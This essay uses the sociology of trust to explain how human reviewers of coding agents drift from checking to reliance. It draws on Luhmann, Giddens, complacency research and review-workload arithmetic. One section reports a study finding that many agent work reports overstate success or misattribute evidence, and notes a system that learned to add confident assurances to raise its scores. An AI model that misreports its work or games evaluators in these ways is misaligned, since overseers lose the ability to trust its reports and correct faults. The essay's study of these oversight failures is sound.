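# When human oversight of AI turns from checking into institutional trust

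## Checking a system and trusting it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people examine what an AI system produces, can correct or stop the system, and are accountable for the result. In practice, this often means that the system's work takes effect only when a particular person, the reviewer, approves it. Sociologists have spent half a century studying how people come to depend on banks, courts and hospitals whose workings they cannot inspect. Their work helps explain how oversight can turn from checking into institutional trust while its procedures stay the same.

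A hypothetical reviewer at a software company approves changes made by a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and takes actions, such as running commands, over many steps. In the first month, the reviewer reads every line, repeats the tests by hand and sends a good deal of work back. By the sixth month, the reviewer looks at a tidy summary and a row of passed tests, then approves each change without reading the code. The written procedure still requires a person to review every change before it goes live. Nobody told the reviewer to read less, and the reviewer might struggle to say when they stopped.

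Verification, or checking, means examining a piece of work closely enough that you would probably find a fault in it. Someone who skims a thousand lines in twenty minutes has verified nothing if they would have missed an ordinary fault. Reliance means acting on work as if it were sound, whether or not anyone has checked it. A careful reviewer also relies on the work, after checking it.

Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, describe the behavioural side of trust as acting as if other people's uncertain future conduct were certain, when a disappointment would do harm. On its cognitive side, they add, trust begins when people no longer need or want further evidence. Institutional trust is reliance on a system because of the rules, sanctions and people one believes stand behind it. *Data for sale*, a paper on sharing health data with companies, gives the everyday example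 of hiring a lawyer. The client knows nothing about the lawyer personally but is reassured by the systems within which lawyers work.

An approval records only that a reviewer relied on the work by letting it take effect. The log entry holds a name, a time and the word "approved", and it is the same whether the reviewer traced every branch of the code or only glanced at the summary. Frederiksen (2017), in *Trust*, reports that the political theorist Russell Hardin separated trust, which is an expectation in someone's mind, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the other party, and separated both from the act of entrusting something, which introduces the risk. A log of approvals records acts of entrusting, but not the expectation behind each act or the grounds for that expectation.

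### Luhmann on trust in systems

The fullest account of trust in systems comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who set it out in two texts twenty years apart. The first, a short book published in German in 1968, appears in a revised translation with a second short book in *Trust and Power* (2017). Luhmann was building a general theory of society as a set of communication systems, which many sociologists don't find useful. Kroeger argues in *Unlocking the treasure trove* that the account of trust can inform research without the rest of the theory, and only that account matters for oversight.

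In Luhmann's account, the function of trust is to reduce "complexity," his word for the future holding far more possibilities than can ever come about. A person who tried to prepare for all of them could not act at all. People can also reduce complexity by prediction, gathering facts about causes until most futures look too remote to plan for. But as Lewis and Weigert point out, nobody has the time or the means to do that for everything. Trust is faster because the person who trusts simply lives as though certain possible outcomes will not happen. Distrust also reduces complexity, since it prescribes suspicion and monitoring, but it takes more effort. In Frederiksen's summary of Luhmann, mistrust, unlike trust, obliges a person to investigate and calculate.

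In this technical sense, the reviewer practises distrust in the first month, though without hostility, and has stopped by the sixth, which saves effort. But the risk remains. Drawing on Luhmann's book, Gruber (2020) argues in *Personal Trust and System Trust in the Sharing Economy* that trust compensates for uncertainty by settling how much of it is tolerable, without eliminating any. The coding agent makes faults at the same rate the day after the reviewer stops reading as it did the day before, but people are less likely to catch them.

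People in a large society can't get to know everyone they depend on, as they can in a small community, and Luhmann argued that they rely heavily on trust in systems instead. His standard example is money. *Systemvertrauen und Journalismus im Neoliberalismus* (Schmidt, 2021), a German study of system trust and journalism, quotes his argument that whoever trusts in the stability of money assumes that a system works, and trusts in that working rather than in any known person. Lewis and Weigert give the examples of people buying an appliance from a stranger because a corporation's warranty backs the sale, and selling a house to a stranger because the state will enforce the contract. This kind of trust starts with the impression that "everything seems in proper order", which a tidy summary and a row of passed tests readily create.

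Di Luzio (2004), in *Trust in Professions*, draws several further properties of system trust from Luhmann's book. A steady run of good experiences is enough for system trust, without the inner guarantee that friends give one another. People do not have to learn it afresh each time. A single disappointment does not destroy it, because people trust the whole diffuse system rather than the part that failed. Lay people can hardly test a system, since doing so takes a high degree of technical knowledge. The testing therefore has to happen inside the system, through explicit and even formal controls that work whatever the motives of the individuals involved. Trusting a system includes trusting that such controls exist and function.

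This last assumption is reasonable for a patient or a bank customer, but it causes trouble when a reviewer of AI work makes it. A patient who does not check a doctor's reasoning leaves the profession's controls in place, whereas a reviewer who does not check an agent's code removes a control, often the one that everybody further along depends on. The manager assumes that changes are safe because a person reviews them, while that person assumes they are safe because the tests passed, the vendor is reputable and earlier changes caused no complaints. Di Luzio remarks in a footnote that the old puzzle of who guards the guardians may matter less in system trust, because people presuppose that the controls are reliable. That may describe the public's attitude correctly, but when a guardian presupposes the same thing, the system has a fault that nobody outside can see.

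### Trust, confidence and the missing decision

Luhmann made a new distinction between trust and confidence in a 1988 chapter, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann 2000, electronic edition). Both are expectations that may be disappointed, but they differ in whether the person sees a choice. Confidence is the normal case. People go for a Sunday walk without considering that a car might leave the road and hit them. They have no alternative in mind, and without confidence they would live in permanent uncertainty. Trust means choosing one action over others despite the possible disappointment, as when someone buys a used car or leaves a new babysitter alone in the apartment.

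Confidence and trust also differ in how people react when they are let down. A person whose confidence fails blames something external, while a person whose trust fails has to consider their own part in it and may regret the choice. In Luhmann's view, the difference depends on whether people connect a harm with their own earlier behaviour, not on how likely the harm is.

He adds that trust comes into play only where the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought, a condition that discussions of AI tend to skip. Otherwise a person is just calculating, and would take the action anyway. Much approval on sight is harmless in this way. If an agent has corrected a spelling mistake on a help page and the worst outcome is another spelling mistake, approving the change without checking it simply saves effort. Approving a change to the payment code on sight does involve trust, because an error there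 could do more damage than the change is worth, and the code may look just as tidy on the screen.

Luhmann thought that confidence and trust could each turn into the other. Confidence can become trust when people find, or come to believe, that they could avoid the relationship. Elections have this effect to some extent in politics. Trust can revert to confidence once the opinion spreads that voting has no real influence on what politicians do. People may still vote, but they no longer experience it as a choice with consequences. Similarly, it is largely up to patients whether they regard seeing a doctor as a risky decision or as unavoidable dependence on the medical system.

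That reversion is the best available description of what happens to the reviewer. Early on, approving a change without reading it would have been an uncomfortable decision. The reviewer might have made it once or twice, knowing they would have themselves to blame for any fault. By the sixth month, the reviewer no longer considers reading the code. Approval on sight has stopped being a choice, so nobody makes a decision that could be recorded, and nobody would say they took the risk. The change is quiet in this sense. Luhmann wrote of large social systems that there is "neither the need nor even the occasion to decide about confidence" in them. The reviewer is now in much the same position, even though opening the file would take one click.

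The analogy is limited because a reviewer who clicks to approve changes today can go back to reading them tomorrow, whereas Luhmann's confidence belongs to systems such as the economy, from which nobody can withdraw. But he defines confidence by the alternatives a person considers, not those physically open to them, so the definition still covers this case. If there were too many changes for the reviewer to read, the dependence would be close to the kind he had in mind. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish confidence from trust, since Luhmann allows that trust can also become routine. An experienced reviewer may approve quickly, knowing exactly what has gone unread and accepting the consequences. The reaction to a failure is a better sign, because "I should have read that one" suggests trust, while "The tool let us down" suggests confidence. If everyone on a team reacts in the second way, nobody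 has taken responsibility for the risk for some time.

Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger describes the loss of ownership more precisely. A risk exists only as part of someone's decision, while a danger comes from outside. Once the reviewer no longer thinks of checking as an option, a possible fault in the agent's work changes from a risk the reviewer takes into a danger the reviewer faces. The company's rules may well still hold the person who signed responsible. After an accident, an investigator reading the log will see a failure to check, and therefore a risk, even though the reviewer saw no decision to make.

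Whether a reviewer has trust or confidence in an AI affects how they respond to doubt. Luhmann argued that people who lose trust withdraw from the activity, for example by not investing or not seeing the doctor, while people who lose confidence become dissatisfied and alienated, which may have no immediate effect on the system. A reviewer who still trusts the AI can act on a doubt by sending the next change back. A reviewer whose trust has become confidence is more likely to complain about AI but keep approving the changes.

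As Schmidt notes, Luhmann's 1988 chapter replaces his older term "system trust" with "confidence" without comment, and the switch has confused readers since. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, treats the two terms as names for one form of trust and contrasts it with personal trust. The passages Schmidt quotes from Luhmann's earlier book give this reading some support, since they already describe system trust as so unavoidable that people are hardly aware of giving it, and add that going unnoticed helps keep it secure. But Schmidt also raises the objection that if trust has to be voluntary, as everyday usage and many definitions require, dependence without an alternative may not count as trust. For the study of oversight, it is more useful to keep both terms and distinguish them. Institutional trust concerns the grounds for reliance, namely the rules and people believed to stand behind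 a system, while confidence concerns whether the person still sees that reliance as a choice. A reviewer can have institutional trust and know it, but it becomes a problem when it takes the form of confidence, because the reviewer's job is to keep choosing whether to rely on the system.

### What the reviewer relies on

"I trust the AI" leaves out what the AI is trusted to do. According to Frederiksen, Hardin complained that research on trust generalises too freely, when trust always has the form "A trusts B in regards to X". In AI work, B is especially ambiguous because it can be the model, the company that makes it, or the wider arrangement of rules and inspectors around both.

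Reliance on the model concerns how this particular system performs on this kind of task, and the natural evidence is experience with it. The American sociologist Lynne Zucker called trust that grows out of past dealings or reputation "process-based", and Frederiksen notes that it generalises poorly beyond the relationship that produced it. A reviewer who has seen six months of sound bug fixes has some evidence about the next one, but much less about the agent's first attempt to move a customer database, or about a new version of the model that the vendor installs under the same product name.

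Relying on the company means trusting its people to test what they sell, report the faults they find and give customers the same account they give one another. Such candor does not guarantee that a model is good at the reviewer's task, and a careless company can release a model that currently happens to be good at it.

The wider arrangement includes laws, outside auditors, contracts that make somebody pay for damage, and the buyer's own safeguards, including reviewers. Zucker calls trust that rests on such structures "institution-based". It can exist between complete strangers, because law, professions and bureaucracies shape what each side may expect of the other. But it has a limit, as the appliance with its warranty shows. The warranty is a good reason to buy the machine without taking it apart, because the buyer will get the money back if it breaks, but it does not keep the machine from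 breaking. Similarly, a rule that makes a vendor liable for faulty code gives a reviewer's employer some protection against loss but gives the reviewer no information about the code on the screen.

When people run the three together, they mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. They take six smooth months with the model as a reason to think that someone must be inspecting it, and the existence of a regulator as a reason to approve this afternoon's change. Theory would predict this confusion, since di Luzio observes that the object of system trust stays abstract and people cannot quite say what they trust. The same vagueness helps their trust survive bad news. A team can blame a failed change on a quirk of the model and think no worse of the vendor. If the vendor then misleads its customers, the team can still reflect that the model has always worked for them.

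*The Problem of Trust Without Intimacy* equates institutional trust with what the British sociologist Anthony Giddens called faceless trust. But even faceless systems have access points, where a lay person meets someone or something that represents the system. The reviewer's access point is a screen with a summary on it, and the reviewer's beliefs about the model, the company and the inspectors have to come largely through that screen. Warranted reliance rests on good evidence and would weaken if the evidence did. Whether the reviewer's belief meets that standard depends on whether the evidence is about the model, the company or the inspectors.

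## Where reviewers meet a system they cannot inspect

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) developed the idea of access points to explain how people can rely on technical knowledge they do not have. He starts from expert systems, his term for organised bodies of technical or professional knowledge, not computer programs. When he climbs the stairs at home, he writes, he knows that the structure could in principle collapse and very little about how the architect and the builder worked. He has to trust their competence, but his faith is mainly in the knowledge they applied, which he usually cannot check. He depends on several more such systems when he drives to the airport and boards a plane.

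Expert systems let people depend on strangers far away. Giddens calls this "disembedding", the lifting of social relations out of their local setting, and he thinks money has the same effect. Experts subject technical knowledge to impersonal tests and public criticism, and regulators often license the machines and monitor the manufacturers. Lay people follow almost none of this, and their trust rests partly on experience that such systems usually work and partly on what Giddens calls faith. He defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, for a given set of outcomes, where that confidence expresses faith in someone's honour or love, or in the correctness of technical principles. People need to trust a system only because they lack complete knowledge of how it works.

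Giddens adopted much of Luhmann's account but did not limit the word "trust" to people weighing alternatives. He saw trust as a kind of confidence, usually a continuous state. People build trust in expert systems into their daily routines, largely because they have little choice. He described this trust as a "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed". Someone who dislikes fluoridated water can buy bottled water or move to another area, but refusing piped water altogether would be extreme. He also warned against seeing this trust as mere passive dependence, since people combine deference with scepticism in different proportions.

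A reviewer is in a similar position if the employer has chosen the agent, set the deadlines and reduced the team, even though the reviewer can still easily open the code. Luhmann's distinction is better for asking whether the reviewer sees a choice, while Giddens helps explain why the choice may be a poor one.

### What happens at an access point

Giddens separates two kinds of commitment. Facework commitments are trust relations that people sustain or express in each other's presence. Faceless commitments are faith in money or expert systems. The two meet at access points, where people encounter a system's representatives. Giddens thinks most faceless trust involves such encounters, though some does not.

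The representative's manner matters a good deal in these encounters. Giddens mentions the judge's gravity, the doctor's solemn professionalism and the cabin crew's cheerfulness. Everyone understands that the lay person needs reassurance about both the individuals and the knowledge behind them. He thinks a cabin crew's studied calm probably reassures passengers as much as any announcement of safety statistics.

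Experts also control what lay people see. Giddens borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's terms "frontstage" and "backstage" and gives several reasons why so much expert work happens backstage. Some of it needs special equipment or concentration. Experts also make mistakes, and patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about every error. Luck plays some part in even the most careful work, and experts presume that lay people would rather not see how often. Someone checking the work would want to see these mistakes and strokes of luck.

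Access points can therefore destroy trust as well as build it. Giddens calls them "places of vulnerability" for expert systems, because lay scepticism meets professional claims there. A householder whose heating engineers keep failing may learn to repair the heating. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may give up shares, but can hardly give up using money. Others become cynical but carry on as before.

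Goffman used "facework" to describe how individuals keep their conduct consistent with their "face", the positive value they claim through the way they present themselves. Giddens used the word for conduct that supports trust in a system. Kroeger (2017), in *FACEWORK*, found that later writers had confused the two meanings, and proposed a formal definition. Knowles and Richards (2021) quote it in *The Sanction of Authority*, their work on public trust in AI: facework is "the translation of interpersonal trust into trust which pertains to an institutional system". This translation depends on the system's representatives using their own agency to devise behaviour that can signal trustworthiness, and on observers seeing them draw on the system's rules and resources.

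This last condition adds to Giddens's account. A pleasant manner may make a patient like a doctor, but it gives the patient no reason to trust medicine. A patient who sees the doctor check the allergy record before prescribing can infer that medicine has rules and that doctors follow them. Under this definition, facework consists of signals, which may be misleading.

In *Trusting Organizations*, Kroeger (2012) describes how trust passes from a representative to an organisation. An outsider trusts the representative in their role, and extends that trust to the organisation if the representative's conduct seems typical of it. Representatives combine prescribed routines with improvisation, and outsiders often cannot tell which is which, so an organisation can get credit for one employee's talent. A poor representative can damage trust in the organisation even if they seem untypical, because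 the organisation gave them the job.

### Five access points in AI oversight

A reviewer of AI work can meet the system at five main access points, and at most of them no person is present.

Many coding agents show a permission prompt before a risky action. The reviewer sees the command the agent wants to run, and perhaps a line about its purpose, but not the larger plan or many of the command's effects. If the command runs a script, for example, the prompt may show the script's name but not its contents. Still, refusing at this point prevents the action, whereas tests and reports usually arrive after the agent has done the work.

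Passing tests are stronger evidence, since a computer has run the software and found no failure of the kind the tests look for. But the reviewer sees only a row of green marks, and may not know what the tests cover, who wrote them or how closely the test conditions resemble real use. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task may affect both. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing human-written and AI-written code. When asked what most often satisfies a reviewer enough to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour for human code, but only 23.8% did for AI code. For AI code, 55.2% said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may do less than they say.

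The model's manner of speaking comes closest to what Giddens meant by demeanour. The reviewer sees fluent, orderly prose, which may read the same whether the agent tested a result or guessed it. Kroeger distinguishes signals that representatives give on purpose from those they give off unintentionally, and with human colleagues the unintentional ones are useful. A junior developer may hesitate over the part they did not understand, and an experienced reviewer will look there first. A model's wording may also carry some information about how likely it is to be right, but the reviewer cannot see the training that shaped the wording and has no easy way to learn how far to rely on it.

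AI developers also publish safety reports, often called "system cards", about the tests they ran on a model before release. A reader learns which dangers the company looked for and what it found, but doesn't see unpublished tests or staff disagreements over the results. Nor does the reader learn how the model behaves in their own setup, which the company probably never tested. One epigraph to Giddens's book is a passage from James Bellini about a nine-page article on the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which the magazine *Soviet Life* published under the heading "Total Safety" in March 1986, a month before the accident. AI developers' reports are much better evidence than that article was, because they often include unflattering results, but the developers still choose what to include.

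The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. It lists changes and some checks, and usually states that the task is complete. It may be the only thing a developer reads before accepting the work. The full log of what the agent read, ran and changed is not in the report. Unlike a hospital patient, who cannot replay an operation, a reviewer can often open this log and compare it with the report.

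### How often work reports go wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared several hundred reports with records of the agents' work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. An unfaithful claim was not necessarily a lie, and the absence of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

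To measure how common such claims are, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random and selected one complete report from each session that had one, for a total of 467. They excluded 16 reports that were outside the study's scope and 16 whose status they could not settle. One author compared each of the remaining 435 reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

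Yang and colleagues say the figure describes only their sample, not the whole collection. They could not settle every claim and may have overlooked others, so the sample may contain more unfaithful reports than they identified. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to log their sessions publicly, so reports inside companies may differ. The figure doesn't mean that 37% of the work was faulty, because an agent can do a job properly but miscount the files it created, or fail and report the failure accurately.

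The researchers used a separate set of cases to study what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. In each case, the agent had admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. Two authors independently sorted 339 of these claims into categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to a branch that the change request did not use. |
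| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned an older one. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. In the overstated success category, 110 claims were reports of complete work when a required part was missing or wrong. Another 71 were false assurances that the software would handle a particular condition, and 56 were claims that a feature worked, based only on an edit or a limited check.

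One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried the plugin, it hung. A reviewer looking for invented evidence would have found none, because the test result was genuine, but the test had not involved the services that the plugin needed in real use.

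The 69.3% applies only to claims that a user challenged and an agent admitted, so it does not describe the 162 unfaithful reports in the random sample. It may also exaggerate how common overstated success is among unfaithful reports, because users soon notice when a feature does not work, while a wrong explanation of why it now works could go unnoticed for months.

Training might encourage this kind of overstatement. Yang and colleagues point out that automated evaluators can give credit for confident closing language. They cite a system for simulating an agent's environment that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. Developers who train agents on such scores may be teaching them to sound confident as well as to perform the task well.

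Handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A minority of long disputes raised these averages, and the medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes. In one case in ten, agent activity exceeded 32 minutes. These times include the agent's responses and tool use but not the gaps before the user's next message, so they do not measure the user's labour. Resolving a dispute could involve finishing work the agent had already reported as finished, as well as correcting the report.

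Users were also unhappier during these disputes. A language model labelled the emotions in their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They counted 40.28% of the messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% when the first challenges were excluded. Some of the dissatisfaction may reflect annoyance with broken software rather than with the report. Some of these users kept testing the software and told the agent exactly what had failed, unlike Giddens's cynical client, who carries on without expecting anything better.

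Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare the claims in a report with the log. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims that the annotators had identified, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%. The log contains much of what a reviewer needs to know, but a reviewer who reads the detector's verdict instead of the log is relying on another system they cannot inspect.

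### When the reviewer becomes a lay person

Whether somebody is a lay person depends on the system. A surgeon, for example, is a lay person on an aeroplane. A professional reviewer can read code and knows how software fails, but this general expertise does not tell them what a particular change does. If they have not inspected the change, their knowledge of it comes from the access points, as a passenger's knowledge of a flight does.

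AI agents can produce more work than a reviewer has time to inspect. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour, and the agents produce 6,000 lines a day. Reading one day's output would take 20 hours. The reviewer could inspect any one of the changes but not all of them, and is in the position of a lay person with respect to those left unread. Work can also be too difficult to inspect. If an agent uses a mathematical method that the reviewer would need weeks to learn, opening the file does not help much.

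A reviewer has abilities that a patient lacks, such as picking out the riskiest files and asking awkward questions. An experienced developer, for example, might have wondered how anyone could test a plugin's real start-up in 19 milliseconds. These abilities make the reviewer an unusually well-informed lay person, but they help only if the reviewer uses them, and the reviewer must still trust whatever remains unread. Giddens observes that professionals also depend on facework among themselves, and he quotes Deirdre Boden on business people and academics who travel long distances to renew trust with colleagues face to face.

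When a manager relies on a person having reviewed each change, the reviewer is the manager's access point to the system, and a calm "looks good to me" is facework. If the reviewer has seen only a summary and some green marks, the manager's reassurance comes from someone who has not seen the work behind them.

### Whose reputation is at stake

The analogy with AI is weakest here because Giddens's representatives have something to lose. A doctor who wrongly tells a patient that a lump is harmless may have to face the patient again, and perhaps a licensing body. Cabin crew may never see their passengers again, but they share the danger if something goes wrong with the flight. Because of these stakes, a person's demeanour has some value as evidence. A generated report has no reputation to lose, and the agent that produced it may begin the next session with no record of any mistake in it. Kroeger's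 definition of facework requires a representative with agency of their own, so the report is at best a borderline case, though it can still reassure a reviewer as facework would.

The best reply is that the maker's reputation gives reviewers a reason to trust the report. Giddens himself held that everyone knows they are really trusting the system, not the individual who represents it. A company is also easier to judge than a whole expert system because, as Kroeger explains, outsiders can identify a particular organisation, test it in successive dealings and compare it with others. A vendor whose agents constantly reported false successes would lose customers, so vendors have a reason to improve their agents.

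A vendor's good reputation is a fair reason to expect its agent to do reasonably well at common tasks whose failures customers notice, but a much weaker reason to believe a particular report. A doctor may have to answer for one wrong diagnosis, but one false "Done" hardly affects a vendor with millions of users. More seriously, the vendor's reputation depends on customers finding the faults. In the admitted cases that Yang and colleagues studied, the false claims came to light because users challenged them. If reviewers stop challenging reports, they will hear of fewer errors and think better of the vendor, even if its agents are no more accurate than before.

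A company could have people with something to lose deal directly with its customers. But *Trust and Safety*, an interview study from a neighbouring field of the teams that protect users at technology companies, found that such institutional facework was largely absent. Staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do it properly.

Practitioners seem to give the maker's reputation limited weight. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 32.3% said that the AI tool's reputation influenced their initial trust in a change, while 57.5% named the expertise of the person who had prompted the tool. For human code, 77.9% named the author's track record. Respondents were also twice as likely to pause a review over unclear ownership for AI code (29.3% against 14.6%). One said that they could usually discuss the implementation of a human-authored change with its author. The person who prompted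 the agent can also discuss the change and has a reputation to lose, but may have read no more of the code than the reviewer has.

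## Why reviewers stop checking

### More work than anyone can read

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each work an eight-hour day, and its coding agents send them 1,000 changes a day. A careful read takes 20 minutes. The reviewers have 4,800 minutes between them, so they can carefully read at most 240 changes, or 24%, if they do nothing else. Reading every change this carefully would take 42 reviewers. If the ten have to approve everything by evening, they have an average of 4.8 minutes per change.

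Reviewers who receive 1,000 changes a day but have time to read only 240 properly could read those 240 or skim them all. Suppose 5% of the changes contain a fault that matters, and a careful reader catches 60% of the faults in the changes they read. Reading 240 changes at random would then catch about seven of the day's 50 faults. Skimming everything would do better only if reviewers caught more than 14.4% of the faults while spending under five minutes on each change. Reviewers who can tell which changes are risky will do better than if they read at random, but the log may show 1,000 approvals whichever method they use.

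*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general constraint: review has substance only while the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the time reviewers have. Past that point, reviewers skip some items or give all of them less attention, so they detect a smaller share of the faults and the organisation hears of fewer. If the ten reviewers could read everything carefully, they would find 30 faults a day. If they skim and find only five, a manager looking at those figures might conclude that the agents had improved.

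Hiring more reviewers may not postpone overload for long when the workload compounds. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The paper is theoretical and concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit work. A company can also reduce its workload by running fewer AI agents, whereas a patent office cannot limit its number of applicants.

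*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a prediction by the AI developer Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Few companies seem likely to want such a bottleneck. The paper argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

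### When a check pays

Reviewers may also stop checking when they do have time to read, and sometimes they are right to. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the fault rate (the share of changes that contain a fault that matters), d is the detection rate, L is the loss if such a fault goes live, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that an average check prevents.

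Suppose a careful read costs $30 of the reviewer's time and catches 60% of faults, and each fault that goes live costs the company $2,000. Checking breaks even when 2.5% of changes, or one in 40, contain a fault (30 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000)). Below that rate, the company saves money by not reading the changes.

But the reviewer seldom bears the whole loss. If a tenth of it falls on them, as lost time and embarrassment, L is $200 for the reviewer, and checking is worthwhile for them only above a fault rate of 25%. Between 2.5% and 25%, a reviewer who stops reading acts in their own interest but leaves everyone else worse off. At a fault rate of 10%, for example, each check takes $30 of work and saves the company $120 but the reviewer only $12.

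An average loss can obscure the changes where a fault would cost the most. If a fault in the payment code would cost $200,000, checking that code saves the company money on average at any fault rate above 0.025%, or one change in 4,000. The fault rate is also harder to know than the rule implies, because reviewers estimate it partly from the faults they find. Once they stop reading, they lose much of the evidence that they should start again. A new version of the model could double the fault rate without anyone on the team noticing for some time.

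Some people describe something like this sum, though they don't work through it explicitly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had been doing well. One had examined the system's work at first and later decided, "I can offload this." Another knew they weren't checking and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. But a third said that when they were really busy they might not even notice, and the rule cannot explain an unnoticed lapse.

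### Attention under steady success

Psychologists studied such lapses in aviation long before coding agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

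*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught either 14 or nine. The researchers had told everyone that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision. When the routine's reliability varied, people's detection rate soon passed 80%, but when it was constant, the rate stayed low. Surprisingly, people whose routine consistently missed seven of the 16 malfunctions were about as complacent as people whose routine consistently missed two, with no significant difference between them.

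The 1993 experiments also showed that complacency depends on having other tasks to do. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how the automation's reliability varied. A reviewer who approves an agent's changes between meetings and their own programming is more like the participants who also had to fly the aircraft.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the last two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence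 in the solution at four or five out of five.

A visible failure seems to have made people more attentive only briefly. When a silent fault immediately followed a task with a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in one of 11. One correct task may have been enough to make them less careful. The comparison rests on 12 people in one group and six in the other, and their tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Across all tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

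The participants worked under conditions that should have favoured checking. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, and participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their success rate rose from 10 out of 36 in the first round to 18 out of 35 in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice may explain part of that rise, but reviewers at work usually do not get such results to learn from.

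### Faults too rare to expect

Reviewers of a good agent see faults much less often than those participants did, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Radiologists raised this concern first, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues then brought it into laboratory research on visual search, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts. In their 2005 experiment, people searched simulated baggage scans for targets. When the researchers cut the share of scans containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

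Even trained specialists miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases had it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes similar results from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

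Some of these misses may be accidental, since searchers who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses fell when people could correct their last answer (*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*). An "undo" button might therefore help a reviewer who notices a fault just after approving a change, but not one who never looked at the faulty line.

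The more recent *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) concerns people who label images to train AI. It reanalyses data, first reported in 2021, from students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven people raised the miss rate. If each person has a 48.9% chance of recognising a cancerous cell, and they err independently, the chance that at least two out of three recognise it is 48.4%, and it falls further as the group grows.

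In code review, one objection is usually enough to hold up a change, so a second reviewer can only increase the number of faults caught. But the increase will be small if both reviewers expect to find nothing and skim the same files.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the ordinary work at 20% and varied the share in a separate stream of images on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. So people's judgement can depend on how often they have recently seen faults, even when the real fault rate has not changed.

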